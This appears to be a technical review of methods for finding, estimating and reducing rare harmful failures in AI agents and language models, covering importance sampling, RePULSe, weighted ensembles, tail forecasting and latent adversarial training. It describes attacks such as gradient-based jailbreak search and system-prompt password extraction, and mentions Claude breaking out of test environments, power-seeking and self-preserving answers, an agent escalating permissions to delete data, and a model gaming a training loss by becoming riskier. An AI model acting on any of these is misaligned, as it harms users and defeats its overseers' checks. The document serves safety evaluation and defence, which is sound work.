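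Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, worked without a graded score. One of their agents controlled a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once every 110,000 episodes, too rarely to learn from. Earlier versions had fallen much more often, so the researchers trained a network on those failures to use the starting position and the agent's stage of training to predict the probability of a fall.

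To find a failure, they sampled many starting positions and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they used a proposal proportional to

$$p(x)\sqrt{f(x)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of failure from starting position $x$. The square root appears because the same starting position can lead to a fall on one run and not on another. If the predictions are right, this proposal gives the smallest possible variance.

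The predictor can be wrong about how often the final agent fails and still be useful, because it only has to rank starting positions by risk. If its predictions are all ten times too high, the ranking and the proposal stay the same. This works if older agents fail in similar ways to the final one, as they did in both tasks that Uesato and colleagues tried.

Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Under random testing, 36 versions never failed, so there was no way to choose among them. Using the guided tests, they picked one that was over three times as reliable. They call this selection an extremely naive form of adversarial training, and it is the only part of their work in which the search led to a safer agent.

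Xu and colleagues apply the proposal throughout each episode. They treat the agent's surroundings as an opponent that learns, step by step, which disturbances tend to end in failure. In their simplest test, an agent had to reach a goal on a small grid while avoiding moving lava. The policy stayed fixed here too.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the cars around a self-driving car to test it. Most of the time, these background cars drive as people do. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability, and importance weights afterwards correct for the changed probability.

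Ordinary reinforcement learning couldn't train the background cars, because almost every moment of driving is uneventful. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted every moment without a real possibility of a crash and joined the rest together, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment. The background cars then learned to cause crashes, while cars trained on all the data made no progress. In the highway simulation, the crash rate rose from about one in 6.3 million tests to one in 310. After reweighting, the rates of different types of crash matched those from ordinary simulated traffic.

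They also tested a real car on two closed tracks, with virtual traffic fed into its driving software.

The table compares the number of runs needed with and without these methods.

| Work | Task | Plain sampling | Learned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Find one driving failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Uesato and colleagues | Find one humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Uesato and colleagues | Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
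| Uesato and colleagues | Estimate the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | Estimate the failure rate in the grid | 19,306 | 552 |
| Feng and colleagues | Estimate the highway crash rate | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Feng and colleagues | Estimate the roundabout crash rate | 8.9 million | 3,760 |

Xu and colleagues' method learns where to sample as it goes, so its 552 episodes include those used for learning. The other figures leave out the effort of learning, which can be large. The median time to find a humanoid failure fell from 77 hours to six minutes, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes, so the overall speed-up was about 61-fold, not several hundredfold. The estimates also had different accuracy targets, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods.

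A rising number of failures can be misleading. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, background cars that learned only from data from their current policy caused more and more crashes, but the resulting test underestimated the true crash rate. Collecting data with a fixed policy solved this.

Feng and colleagues left training the self-driving car to future work. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that a driving algorithm has since been trained on simulated near misses as well as crashes, and that its safety performance improved by 90% in tests at the university's track. This is the most direct evidence from driving that training on simulated failures can make an agent safer.

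### What changes for language models

A developer can make a driving simulator more dangerous by adding ice, but a chatbot has no equivalent setting. The randomness in a conversation comes from what users write and which tokens the model samples. Nobody knows the exact probability of a user's prompt, so a developer can't calculate importance weights for new prompts.

Importance weights are easier to compute for replies. The proposal can be a second language model, and both models assign an exact probability to any reply, so the weight is the ratio of those two probabilities.

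Agents that work in test environments are a partial exception, because developers control those environments. For example, a developer could leave the internet connection open in one exercise in ten, although this only became an obvious thing to vary after Claude's break-ins.

Long replies make the weights unstable. The weight for a reply is a product with one factor for each token:

$$w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

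If $p$ gives each token of a 400-token reply 2% more probability than $q$ does, the weight is $1.02^{400}$, or about 2,800, so a few replies can dominate the estimate.

The reward model also has to detect failures in place of the simulator. A driving simulator records whether two cars have collided, but a reward model only estimates whether a reply is harmful. A proposal that learns to produce low-scoring replies may therefore produce harmless nonsense that gets low scores.

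### RePULSe

Zhao and colleagues designed RePULSe ("Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences") to address these difficulties. It trains a second language model to produce the original model's worst replies, then makes the original model less likely to give them.

For each prompt $x$, the second model aims at a target distribution over replies $y$:

$$\sigma(y|x) \propto p(y|x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)}.$$

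Here $p$ is the model in training, $r$ is the reward and β controls the emphasis on low scores. The exponential factor is the same as in exponential tilting. Suppose a failure scores −5 and has a probability of one in a million, while every other reply scores 5. At β = 1, the failure makes up about 2% of the target. At β = 2, it makes up 99.8%. The factor $p(y|x)$ keeps the focus on failures that the model might produce. It also makes the target change as the model learns, so when one failure becomes very unlikely, other failures make up more of the target.

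Nobody can sample from σ directly, so RePULSe learns a proposal $q$, which can start as a copy of $p$. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Sample several replies to each prompt from $q$.
2. Give each reply a weight proportional to $p\,e^{-\beta r}/q$, scaled so that the weights for each prompt add up to one.
3. Use the weighted replies to move $q$ closer to σ.
4. Sample replies from $p$ as well, and update $p$ using both sets.

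The update moves $p$ along

$$E_{p}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla \log p(y|x)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,E_{\sigma}\big[\nabla \log p(y|x)\big].$$

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning. The second directly lowers the probability of replies from the target, and α sets its strength. (This α is unrelated to the risk level in CVaR.) The best values of α were usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Larger values lowered the average reward too much, and smaller ones did too little to reduce bad replies.

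The second term can fix the slowdown that makes rare failures hard to remove. In the earlier one-parameter sketch, halving a one-in-a-million failure rate took about a million units of training. The second term pushes down the log-odds of a failure at nearly the same rate however small its probability becomes. With α = 0.1, halving the failure rate would take about seven units, whether it started at one in a hundred or one in a million. This holds only if the proposal keeps producing the failure. Zhao and colleagues considered a similar penalty called unlikelihood, but that penalty weakens as a token becomes less probable.

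They wanted the proposal $q$ to cover many kinds of bad reply, so they chose an objective that penalises it for missing parts of the target. Another objective mainly penalises replies outside the target, so a proposal can score well by repeating a single failure. One version of the chosen objective still had a feedback loop, in which training made a reply even more likely if all the sampled replies to a prompt were the same. The version they used makes no change in that case.

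### What RePULSe achieved

In the toy experiment with two-token replies, RePULSe was the method that kept reducing the probability of swear words, without lowering the average reward. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a KL penalty. Weak penalties made little difference, but a strong one created a trade-off. The policy with the best combination of reward and KL penalty still produces some bad replies, because the starting model did, so reducing them further means moving away from that optimum. Under the strong penalty, RePULSe reached lower probabilities of bad output than ordinary reinforcement learning with an extra penalty on low rewards, at a similar average return.

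The more realistic experiments used two small chat models, SmolLM-135M, which wrote replies of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B, which wrote up to 100. Both trained on a mixture of 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. A reply counted as bad if its reward fell below −5 for SmolLM or −7 for Llama. The researchers read examples and chose thresholds below which most replies were terrible. These thresholds missed some bad replies but avoided counting a lot of nonsense as bad.

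RePULSe samples from two models, so each update takes about twice as much computation. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave it half as many updates, with two passes through the prompts instead of four. They tried various settings for each method and plotted the share of bad replies against the average return. RePULSe gave the best trade-off for Llama, and for SmolLM in the range where bad replies were least common. Its advantage was larger when all methods got the same number of updates.

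One baseline used the same extra loss but sampled from $p$ instead of a learned proposal. RePULSe outperformed it, so deliberately generating bad replies seems to help beyond the effect of penalising them more.

The researchers also attacked the models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an automated search that adds meaningless-looking text to a prompt. They chose ten held-out prompts by hand, ran the search for 250 steps on each and sampled 1,000 replies. An attack succeeded if any reply fell below the limit. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, though for Llama it did so at higher values of α. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because with only ten prompts, a single prompt changes a model's success rate by ten percentage points.

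None of these experiments measured failures as rare as one in a million. The test of each Llama model used 10,000 replies, so it had only a 1% chance of including a failure that rare. The same reward model provided the training signal and scored the test replies. If it gave high scores to some harmful replies, neither the training nor the test would have detected them.

### When RePULSe is likely to help less

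The experiments used small models and short replies, and the models were close to the point where more training would barely help. Halving the number of updates therefore hurt RePULSe's results very little. With weaker KL penalties, the models had more left to learn. RePULSe could still beat other methods that had trained for two passes, but it was far behind those that had trained for four. A developer who can only do a short run may do better with ordinary updates.

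A greater problem for preventing catastrophes is that $q$ may have no failures to learn from if the starting model rarely fails. In the example with β = 2, failures made up 99.8% of the target. But if $q$ starts as a copy of $p$, five replies have a five-in-a-million chance of including a failure, and importance weights can only emphasise replies that have been sampled.

The graded reward may help here, as it does in the cross-entropy method. If some sampled replies are slightly worse than others, $q$ can move towards them and gradually reach the failures. Zhao and colleagues also tried a target containing only replies that score below a fixed threshold, which worked less well. They suspect this is partly because that target provides no signal when no sampled reply scores below the threshold. But the gradual approach works only if the reward model scores the intermediate replies in the right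 order, and there may be no such series of replies between an ordinary refusal and instructions for making nerve gas.

RePULSe looks for bad replies only to the prompts it is given, so it can't find a failure that depends on an unusual input. Adversarial training could supply the inputs, and RePULSe could then look for rare bad replies to them.

### Where the removed probability goes

The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so making one reply less likely makes others more likely. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with one harmful recipe 90% of the time, a different harmful recipe 9% of the time and a refusal 1% of the time. If training could adjust each reply separately, making the first recipe less likely would shift most of the removed probability to the second recipe, because it was already more likely than the refusal.

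Two things can correct this. The target changes as $p$ changes, so the second recipe will make up a larger share of the target once the first becomes unlikely. Ordinary reinforcement learning also raises the probability of the refusal whenever the model samples it. Both depend on the reward model giving the second recipe a low score. If the reward model scores that recipe as a helpful answer, the recipe can stay likely.

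When training makes an already rare failure less likely, most of the probability it removes will probably go to ordinary replies. But real models share parameters between replies, so closely related failures could become more or less likely.

Zhao and colleagues found that an early version of RePULSe quickly taught the model to give bad replies that were not quite the worst. That version applied ordinary reinforcement learning to replies sampled from the target σ, with their average reward as the baseline. Nearly all of those replies were bad, so the less terrible ones beat the average and became more likely. A higher baseline helped, but the final method instead lowers the probability of every reply sampled from σ.

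A developer should therefore track the share of replies that score just above the limit as well as the share below it. If replies just above the limit become more common during training, the model may be swapping one kind of bad reply for another. Reading a sample of them is the best way to find out.

### What the proposal has to cover

All these methods assume that the proposal covers every failure mode that matters. They can start without a recorded failure, but they need conditions under which failures can happen and a way to recognise or rank them. A proposal that misses a failure mode can still produce plenty of other failures, so the training will look successful.

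With language models, the developer can check the proposal $q$ directly by keeping some recorded failures out of training and calculating how much probability $q$ and $p$ each give them. If $q$ gives a failure less probability than $p$ does, it is worse than plain sampling at finding that failure. Doing this separately for each failure mode shows which ones $q$ gives too little probability, but the check doesn't cover failure modes that nobody has recorded.

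If the current model fails too rarely to train a proposal, the developer could follow Uesato and colleagues and start from a weaker model, such as an earlier version or a copy with its safety training removed. The weaker model will readily produce harmful replies, but they may not resemble the real model's failures. For example, the weaker model might comply at once, while the real model might refuse at first and then give in over several turns. Training the real model against immediate compliance would then do little good.

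Importance weights can expose this mismatch. If the real model gives almost no probability to most of the weaker model's replies, a few replies will carry nearly all the weight, and the effective sample size will be tiny. Reading those few is a quick way to see whether the weaker model's failures are relevant to the real model.

Data from earlier models can't reveal failures that later training introduced. For estimating failure rates, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside guided sampling, and trusting the plain estimate if it finds several failures. At worst, this doubles the amount of sampling. A developer generating training data can do the same, and any failure that appears only in the plain samples points to a gap in the proposal distribution used for guided sampling.

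The proposal $q$ needs protection because, as Zhao and colleagues warn, it is in a sense a model trained to be harmful. Their models were too small to do much damage, but a capable one could be dangerous if somebody leaked or stole it.

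## Measure whether the failure rate has fallen

Training against a search or a proposal distribution removes the failures it produces, so rerunning the same search or proposal afterwards overstates the improvement. For example, if a search reaches only four of a model's ten equally common failure modes, repeating it after training might find 90% fewer failures although the true failure rate has fallen by only 36%.

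Plain sampling from deployment doesn't have this problem, but it requires many cases. For an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate has halved, a developer needs enough cases to expect about 46 failures from the old model and 23 from the new one. If the old model fails once in a million cases, that means 46 million cases from each model. Other methods need fewer cases, but each relies on an assumption about failures that nobody has sampled.

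### Rare inputs

Wu and Hilton compared such methods in a setting simple enough to check the answers. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random inputs, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code. The rare event was harmless. It occurred when the model ranked one particular token as the most probable next token. For each model and type of input, they ran 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often this happened. They picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost never produce the event.

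One approach was importance sampling, which samples more often from inputs that make the target token more likely and uses weights to correct for this. The other was *activation extrapolation*, which doesn't need to find an input that triggers the event. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and estimates how often that activity would vary enough to produce the token. The best version splits each recorded pattern of activity into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 runs give over four billion artificial patterns, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the token. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, although uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

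Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling. But importance sampling works only if it finds inputs that trigger the event, so it can miss the same failures as adversarial search. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but we can easily estimate how often that output occurs by treating the hash as random.

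The ranking of methods also depends on how one scores their mistakes. If the true probability is one in a million, guessing zero and guessing two in a million have the same squared error, although the first guess is far more dangerous. Wu and Hilton used the *Itakura–Saito loss*,

$$\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - \ln\frac{\mu}{\hat\mu} - 1,$$

where $\mu$ is the true probability and $\hat\mu$ is the estimate. It depends only on the ratio of the two, so it treats very rare and moderately rare events alike. But it is infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton had to adjust every method's estimates first, using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

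Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a more general loss:

$$\int_{\mu}^{\hat\mu} (t-\mu)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the risk level in CVaR, controls how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. The loss is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting an honest estimate. Setting $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The table shows the penalties when $\varepsilon$ is negligible, rescaled so that they don't depend on how rare the event is.

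| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94.4 |

Parulekar and Liu also adapted splitting to a model's internal activity. Their method starts with a population of activity patterns, discards those furthest from producing the target token and copies the rest. It then changes the copies slightly at random, keeping them plausible for ordinary inputs, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. It measures plausibility with a distribution fitted to real activity, so the estimate's accuracy depends on that fit.

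In Wu and Hilton's test, splitting had the lowest loss at α = 1.5 for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation for the two-layer model. At α = 2, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. A team that mainly fears missing a catastrophe might therefore prefer the less accurate method. The team should choose the loss before seeing the results, since that choice can determine which method ranks first.

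The errors also changed with rarity, which could distort a before-and-after comparison. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, so it could make a modest reduction look like complete success. Activation extrapolation overestimated the rarest tokens most, so it could hide part of a real reduction. Both studies used random inputs and single tokens, which a developer could simply block. Most harmful behaviour involves long replies to meaningful prompts.

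### Rare outputs

Importance weights are easier to calculate when the prompt is fixed and the randomness comes from the model's reply. Angell and colleagues used them to measure hidden failures on 313 harmful requests. Judged by their single most likely replies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 samples, the share answered harmfully at least once was 74.0% for Llama and 63.9% for Qwen. A developer who compares two versions of a model on one reply per prompt could easily miss a difference like this.

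With so many samples, even a low judge error rate can produce false flags. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless replies. The judge seems to have been more accurate than this on Olmo-3-7B's replies. About 82% of the requests led to no flagged replies from that model, so if the errors were spread evenly over requests, the false-positive rate was at most about one in 50,000. But the judge may make more mistakes on Llama's replies.

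Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate each request's failure probability with fewer samples. They drew replies from a modified copy of the model that fails more often, then reweighted them. They blended the copy with the original model so that every reply the original could give remained possible. For most requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Overall, importance sampling matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

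The evidence is weaker for rarer failures. A reply with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 samples, and the comparison left out requests with no failures in the brute-force samples. Some of the importance sampling estimates are as low as five in a trillion, far too low to check with that comparison.

Small changes in wording also had a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the safety training. Phi-4 had a roughly one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst of the 25 rewordings. A failure rate measured on a fixed list of prompts can therefore be far from the rate in deployment, where people ask the same thing in many ways.

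The researchers then used 30% of the reworded prompts to predict the worst failure probability among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. That was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request on both sides. It doesn't measure how well the method predicts failures on new kinds of request.

Another way to save samples is to measure failures on models where they are common and extrapolate. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, measured failure rates on a series of models between Qwen 3 4B and a less safe variant. The logarithm of the failure rate changed almost linearly along the series, so they extended the line to the original model. They tested the method on prompts that had produced no harmful replies in 100 tries. It predicted which prompts would produce at least one harmful reply in 100,000 tries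 as well as plain sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer replies. This shows that the method can rank prompts by risk, but it could overestimate every failure rate tenfold and still rank the prompts correctly. Pernice and Aranguri also observed the linear trend in only one model, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

### Failures that the proposal misses

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating how often much rarer outputs occur. The method learns a proposal distribution without any examples of the failure, but it needs a graded score that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. A KL penalty keeps the proposal close to the original model, and the algorithm strengthens the penalty when a few importance weights start to dominate.

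Most of their tests estimated the probability that a given token appears anywhere in a reply, which has a convenient reference value. For an ordinary reply $y$ of $L$ tokens and a target token $v$, they calculated

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v \mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}[v \notin y_{<\ell}].$$

This method adds up the probability, at each position in a reply, that the model would choose the target token next, and stops once the token appears. The average of these sums over many replies equals the probability that the token appears. Even replies without the token contribute to the average, so Yang and colleagues could check estimates as small as one in a billion.

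The tests covered over 300 rare events on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. For tokens with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation used to learn the proposal distribution. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to confirm that a failure rate has fallen a thousandfold, but not that it has halved.

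The main danger, as with any proposal, is that it concentrates on the failures that are easiest to produce and misses a whole mode. The failures it samples can still have similar weights, so the effective sample size looks adequate even when the estimate is far too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights can't be used to prove that the proposal covers everything.

How well this works depends largely on the score that guides the proposal. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A score based on the delete command alone would produce many samples in which the agent never gained the permissions. Those samples waste effort but don't bias the estimate, because the judge classifies them as harmless. A score that covered only one way of deleting the data would be worse, because the proposal might miss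 all the others.

Liu and colleagues, who measured how two learned proposals broke down when the definition of "toxic" became looser, avoid a proposal altogether. Their *weighted ensemble* method is a relative of splitting that samples every token from the original model:

1. Start a fixed number of replies, each with an equal share of the total weight.
2. Pause at intervals and group the partial replies by how likely they seem to end in failure.
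3. Copy replies in groups that have few and drop replies from groups that have many. Divide each group's total weight equally among the replies now in it.
4. When all the replies are complete, add up the weights of those that failed.

Suppose 98 of 100 partial replies look harmless and two look worrying. The method could reduce the first group to 50 and copy the second until it also has 50. Each harmless-looking reply then has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each worrying one has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of the 50 worrying replies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure probability is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%.

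Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the program forms the groups. Bad groups can still make it much noisier. In one test, a small model had a probability of about 1.24 in 100,000 of continuing a children's story in a toxic way, and each method could sample 14,336 replies. The table shows how much the estimates varied over 40 runs. The figure for plain sampling is calculated from the probability and the number of replies.

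| Method | Standard deviation of the estimate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble, most consistent version | 2.0 |
| Plain sampling | 2.9 |
| Angell and colleagues' importance sampling | 3.7 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 4.3 |
| Weighted ensemble with random groups | 7.0 |

The most consistent version grouped early partial replies by the model's internal activity and later ones by a toxicity score. It was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, while both proposal methods did worse than plain sampling here. With random groups, 91% of runs estimated the probability as zero. But even the best version's estimates had a standard deviation larger than the probability, so a single run could be badly wrong.

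The weighted ensemble handled the looser definition of toxicity much better than the proposals did. The two proposal methods gave estimates about 60% too low on average, while the ensemble versions that used internal activity were within about 2%. These versions still sampled from the original model, so their samples included newly relevant failures in roughly the right proportions.

The weighted ensemble may sample a failure that gives no early warning somewhat less often than plain sampling would, because the failure is grouped with harmless-looking replies. If the failure's probability is one in a billion, a run of 14,000 replies will almost certainly miss it, and the run's estimate will be too low. The average over many runs is correct only because an occasional run finds the failure and greatly overestimates its probability. Iterative unalignment can reach failures that rare, but only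 if the guiding score leads to them.

A developer could therefore use iterative unalignment for a specific, extremely rare failure, and a weighted ensemble to look for failures that the proposal misses.

### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

Jones and colleagues try to predict rare failures in deployment from the worst prompts in a small test. They first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, $p$, and turn it into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$. The score is about −2.6 when a prompt fails once in a million tries and about 0.4 when it fails half the time. Let $S(\tau)$ be the share of prompts with a score above $\tau$. The method assumes that, for the highest scores,

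$$\ln S(\tau) = a\tau + b,$$

and fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among $n$ prompts, the worst should have a score near the level that only a fraction $1/n$ of prompts exceed. Call that level $Q(n)$. Setting $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$ gives $-\ln n = aQ(n) + b$, so

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

If $a = -2$ and $b = 1$, the forecast is $(6.91 + 1)/2 \approx 3.95$ for a thousand uses and $(13.82 + 1)/2 \approx 7.41$ for a million. Each tenfold increase in use adds about 1.15 to the score.

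Those scores correspond to prompts that almost always fail. For a safer model, the change in probability can be large. The two hypothetical models in the table look equally safe in a test of a thousand prompts.

| Model | a | b | Failure probability of the worst prompt in 1,000 | Failure probability of the worst prompt in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −20 | 0.014% | 6% |
| B | −12 | −33.1 | 0.014% | 0.7% |

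A developer comparing a model before and after training should therefore look at the slope as well as the worst prompt seen so far. Training may lower the scores of the test prompts but leave the slope shallow, in which case the improvement could shrink at a larger scale.

The worst prompt isn't the only concern. If each user's prompt has failure probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure is

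$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues estimate this overall risk by drawing elicitation probabilities from the test data and from the fitted line.

They tested their forecasts on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because they could compute it exactly with a single run of the model. When they used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among as many as 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, that rose to 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure,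 the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

One specific answer poorly represents every possible harmful answer, so they also ran a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet system prompts for jobs such as sales and medicine, and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their predictions of the worst probability were off by an average of five percentage points.

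These experiments extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 1,000 test prompts to one day of ChatGPT's messages would span more than six. The test prompts also came from the same source as the prompts used for the forecast, but real attackers change their prompts as they learn what works.

### Why the forecasts usually err on the safe side

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out where the errors in these forecasts come from. Even if the line were accurate, the worst score among $n$ prompts would exceed $Q(n)$ about 63% of the time, because $Q(n)$ is a typical level, not an upper limit. In practice, a line fitted to ten scores tends to give forecasts that are too high. They show that forecasts are too high on average for nearly every test size and number of top scores that a developer would choose. This is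 consistent with Jones and colleagues' results, in which only 34% of the forecasts were too low.

Part of the bias probably arises because the method fits a line that predicts the logarithm of rarity from the score, then reads that line in reverse to find the score for a given rarity. Random scatter in the scores makes the fitted line shallower, so it reaches one in a million at a more extreme score.

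The shape of the tail can add to this bias or offset it. If very high scores become rare faster than the line predicts, the forecast is even further above the true value. If they become rare more slowly, the forecast moves closer to the true value and can fall below it. Schwarzer and Niekum looked at several scores, including toxicity and reply length, on a million real ChatGPT conversations and found very different tails. A developer can check the fit by using a tenth of the test prompts to forecast the worst score in the rest.

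The most dangerous error occurs when the test misses a rare failure mode. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 triggers a mode that nearly always ends in failure. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of these prompts, while a deployment of a million prompts will contain about 200. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from milder failures, and extrapolating from those scores won't reveal the more serious ones.

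### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model so that the forecasts work better. Their *forecastability loss* compares the forecast with the actual scores in a larger set of cases:

$$L = \sum_j w_j\,\big(\hat Q_j - Y_j\big)^2.$$

Here $Y_j$ is the $j$th-highest score in the larger set, $\hat Q_j$ is the forecast for it, and the weights $w_j$ give each order of magnitude of deployment size about the same influence. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference, with a penalty for losing its existing abilities.

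The forecasts are usually too high, so a model could reduce this loss by becoming more dangerous, which would bring its real scores closer to the forecasts. Early versions often did this. The researchers therefore blocked every part of the update that would make the model riskier on any case. They also redivided the cases into small and large sets at each step, because with a fixed division the model learned to adjust its scores on particular cases.

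In the main experiment, Qwen3-0.6B's system prompt contained a one-token password and an instruction never to reveal it. Most test prompts were moderately effective attempts to extract the password. A few were much stronger attacks, rare enough that the small set seldom included one but the large set almost always did. The researchers defined risk as the probability that the model's next token would be the password. They trained on some passwords and tested on others.

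Training on the forecastability loss cut the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt about 60-fold, so the typical error shrank by a factor of about eight. Neither ordinary safety fine-tuning nor a simple correction to the forecasts cut the squared error even 20-fold. The new method protected the password as well as ordinary fine-tuning did, and changed the model's behaviour on normal conversations less than a hundredth as much. The pattern was the same in a larger model with eight billion parameters, though the gains were smaller and there were only three runs.

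In the other experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in a small grid. Most layouts had no traps, but about one in 670 had many. A small set of layouts usually contained no dangerous ones, while a large set averaged about three. The table compares the results with those of the original agent over 30 runs.

| Method | Average return | Worst-case loss | Squared forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected forecast only | unchanged | unchanged | 6 times smaller |
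| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.18 times as high | 2.6 times smaller | 15 times smaller |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, corrected forecast | 1.18 times as high | 2.6 times smaller | 26 times smaller |
| Forecastability loss | 1.27 times as high | 3.5 times smaller | 14 times smaller |
| Forecastability loss, corrected forecast | 1.27 times as high | 3.5 times smaller | 52 times smaller |

In this table, the loss is how much less return the agent got than it would have on the best possible route. Without the correction, the new method's forecasts were no better than those after ordinary fine-tuning, so its advantage is less clear here than in the password experiment.

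Both experiments needed training data that contained the rare failure mode. The method can stop a known mode from distorting forecasts when a small test misses it, but it cannot do this for a mode that is also absent from the training data. It also makes the forecast a training target, so a developer who uses it needs another way to measure the failure rate afterwards.

### Checking a claimed reduction

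Someone who hears that a model now fails ten times less often can check the claim in several ways:

- Ask whether the measurement used a search or proposal that played no part in training, with the same budget for the old and new models, and whether the testers also sampled some cases plainly.
- Look for an interval on the change itself. If the old model failed 12 times in a million cases and the new one failed four times, the failure rate seems to have fallen by two thirds. But the 95% interval runs from a 92% reduction to a 10% increase. It should be wider still if several failures came from the same prompt template.
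- Check the judge separately on each model. If it caught 90% of the old model's failures but catches only 45% of the new one's, because the new model words them differently, the reported rate will halve without any real improvement. People should label a sample from both models without knowing which model wrote each transcript. The judge's precision needs checking too.
- Check that the prompts and sampling settings match deployment. A test that takes only the most likely reply to each prompt can miss most of the risk, and so can one that never rewords its prompts.
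- Ask for the results for each failure mode. Suppose the old model's 100 failures included 80 rude replies and two sets of instructions for making nerve gas. If training prevents 72 of the rude replies and nothing else, the total falls by 72%, but the model gives out nerve gas instructions as often as before. For a mode with no failures in either test, the report should give both upper bounds from the rule of three, because going from zero to zero is no evidence of a reduction.

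## What to do when no failure can be found

If the logs contain no failures, a long search has found none, and every simulated case ended harmlessly, there are no failures to give more weight in training. The risk may still be high. By the rule of three, ten million clean cases are compatible with 750 failures a day at ChatGPT's volume. A developer can still disturb the model's internal activity until it fails, estimate the risk from the model's structure, have the model ask for help in unfamiliar situations, or train it on broad principles. Each of these options relies on an assumption in place of a known failure.

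### Disturb the model's internal activity

A model may refuse to explain how to make nerve gas in every one of a million samples and still know the answer. *Latent adversarial training* changes the model's internal activity to push it towards complying, then trains it to refuse anyway. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the model into an early part $f$, which turns an input $x$ into a pattern of activity, and a later part $g$, which turns that pattern into an output. Training then solves

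$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

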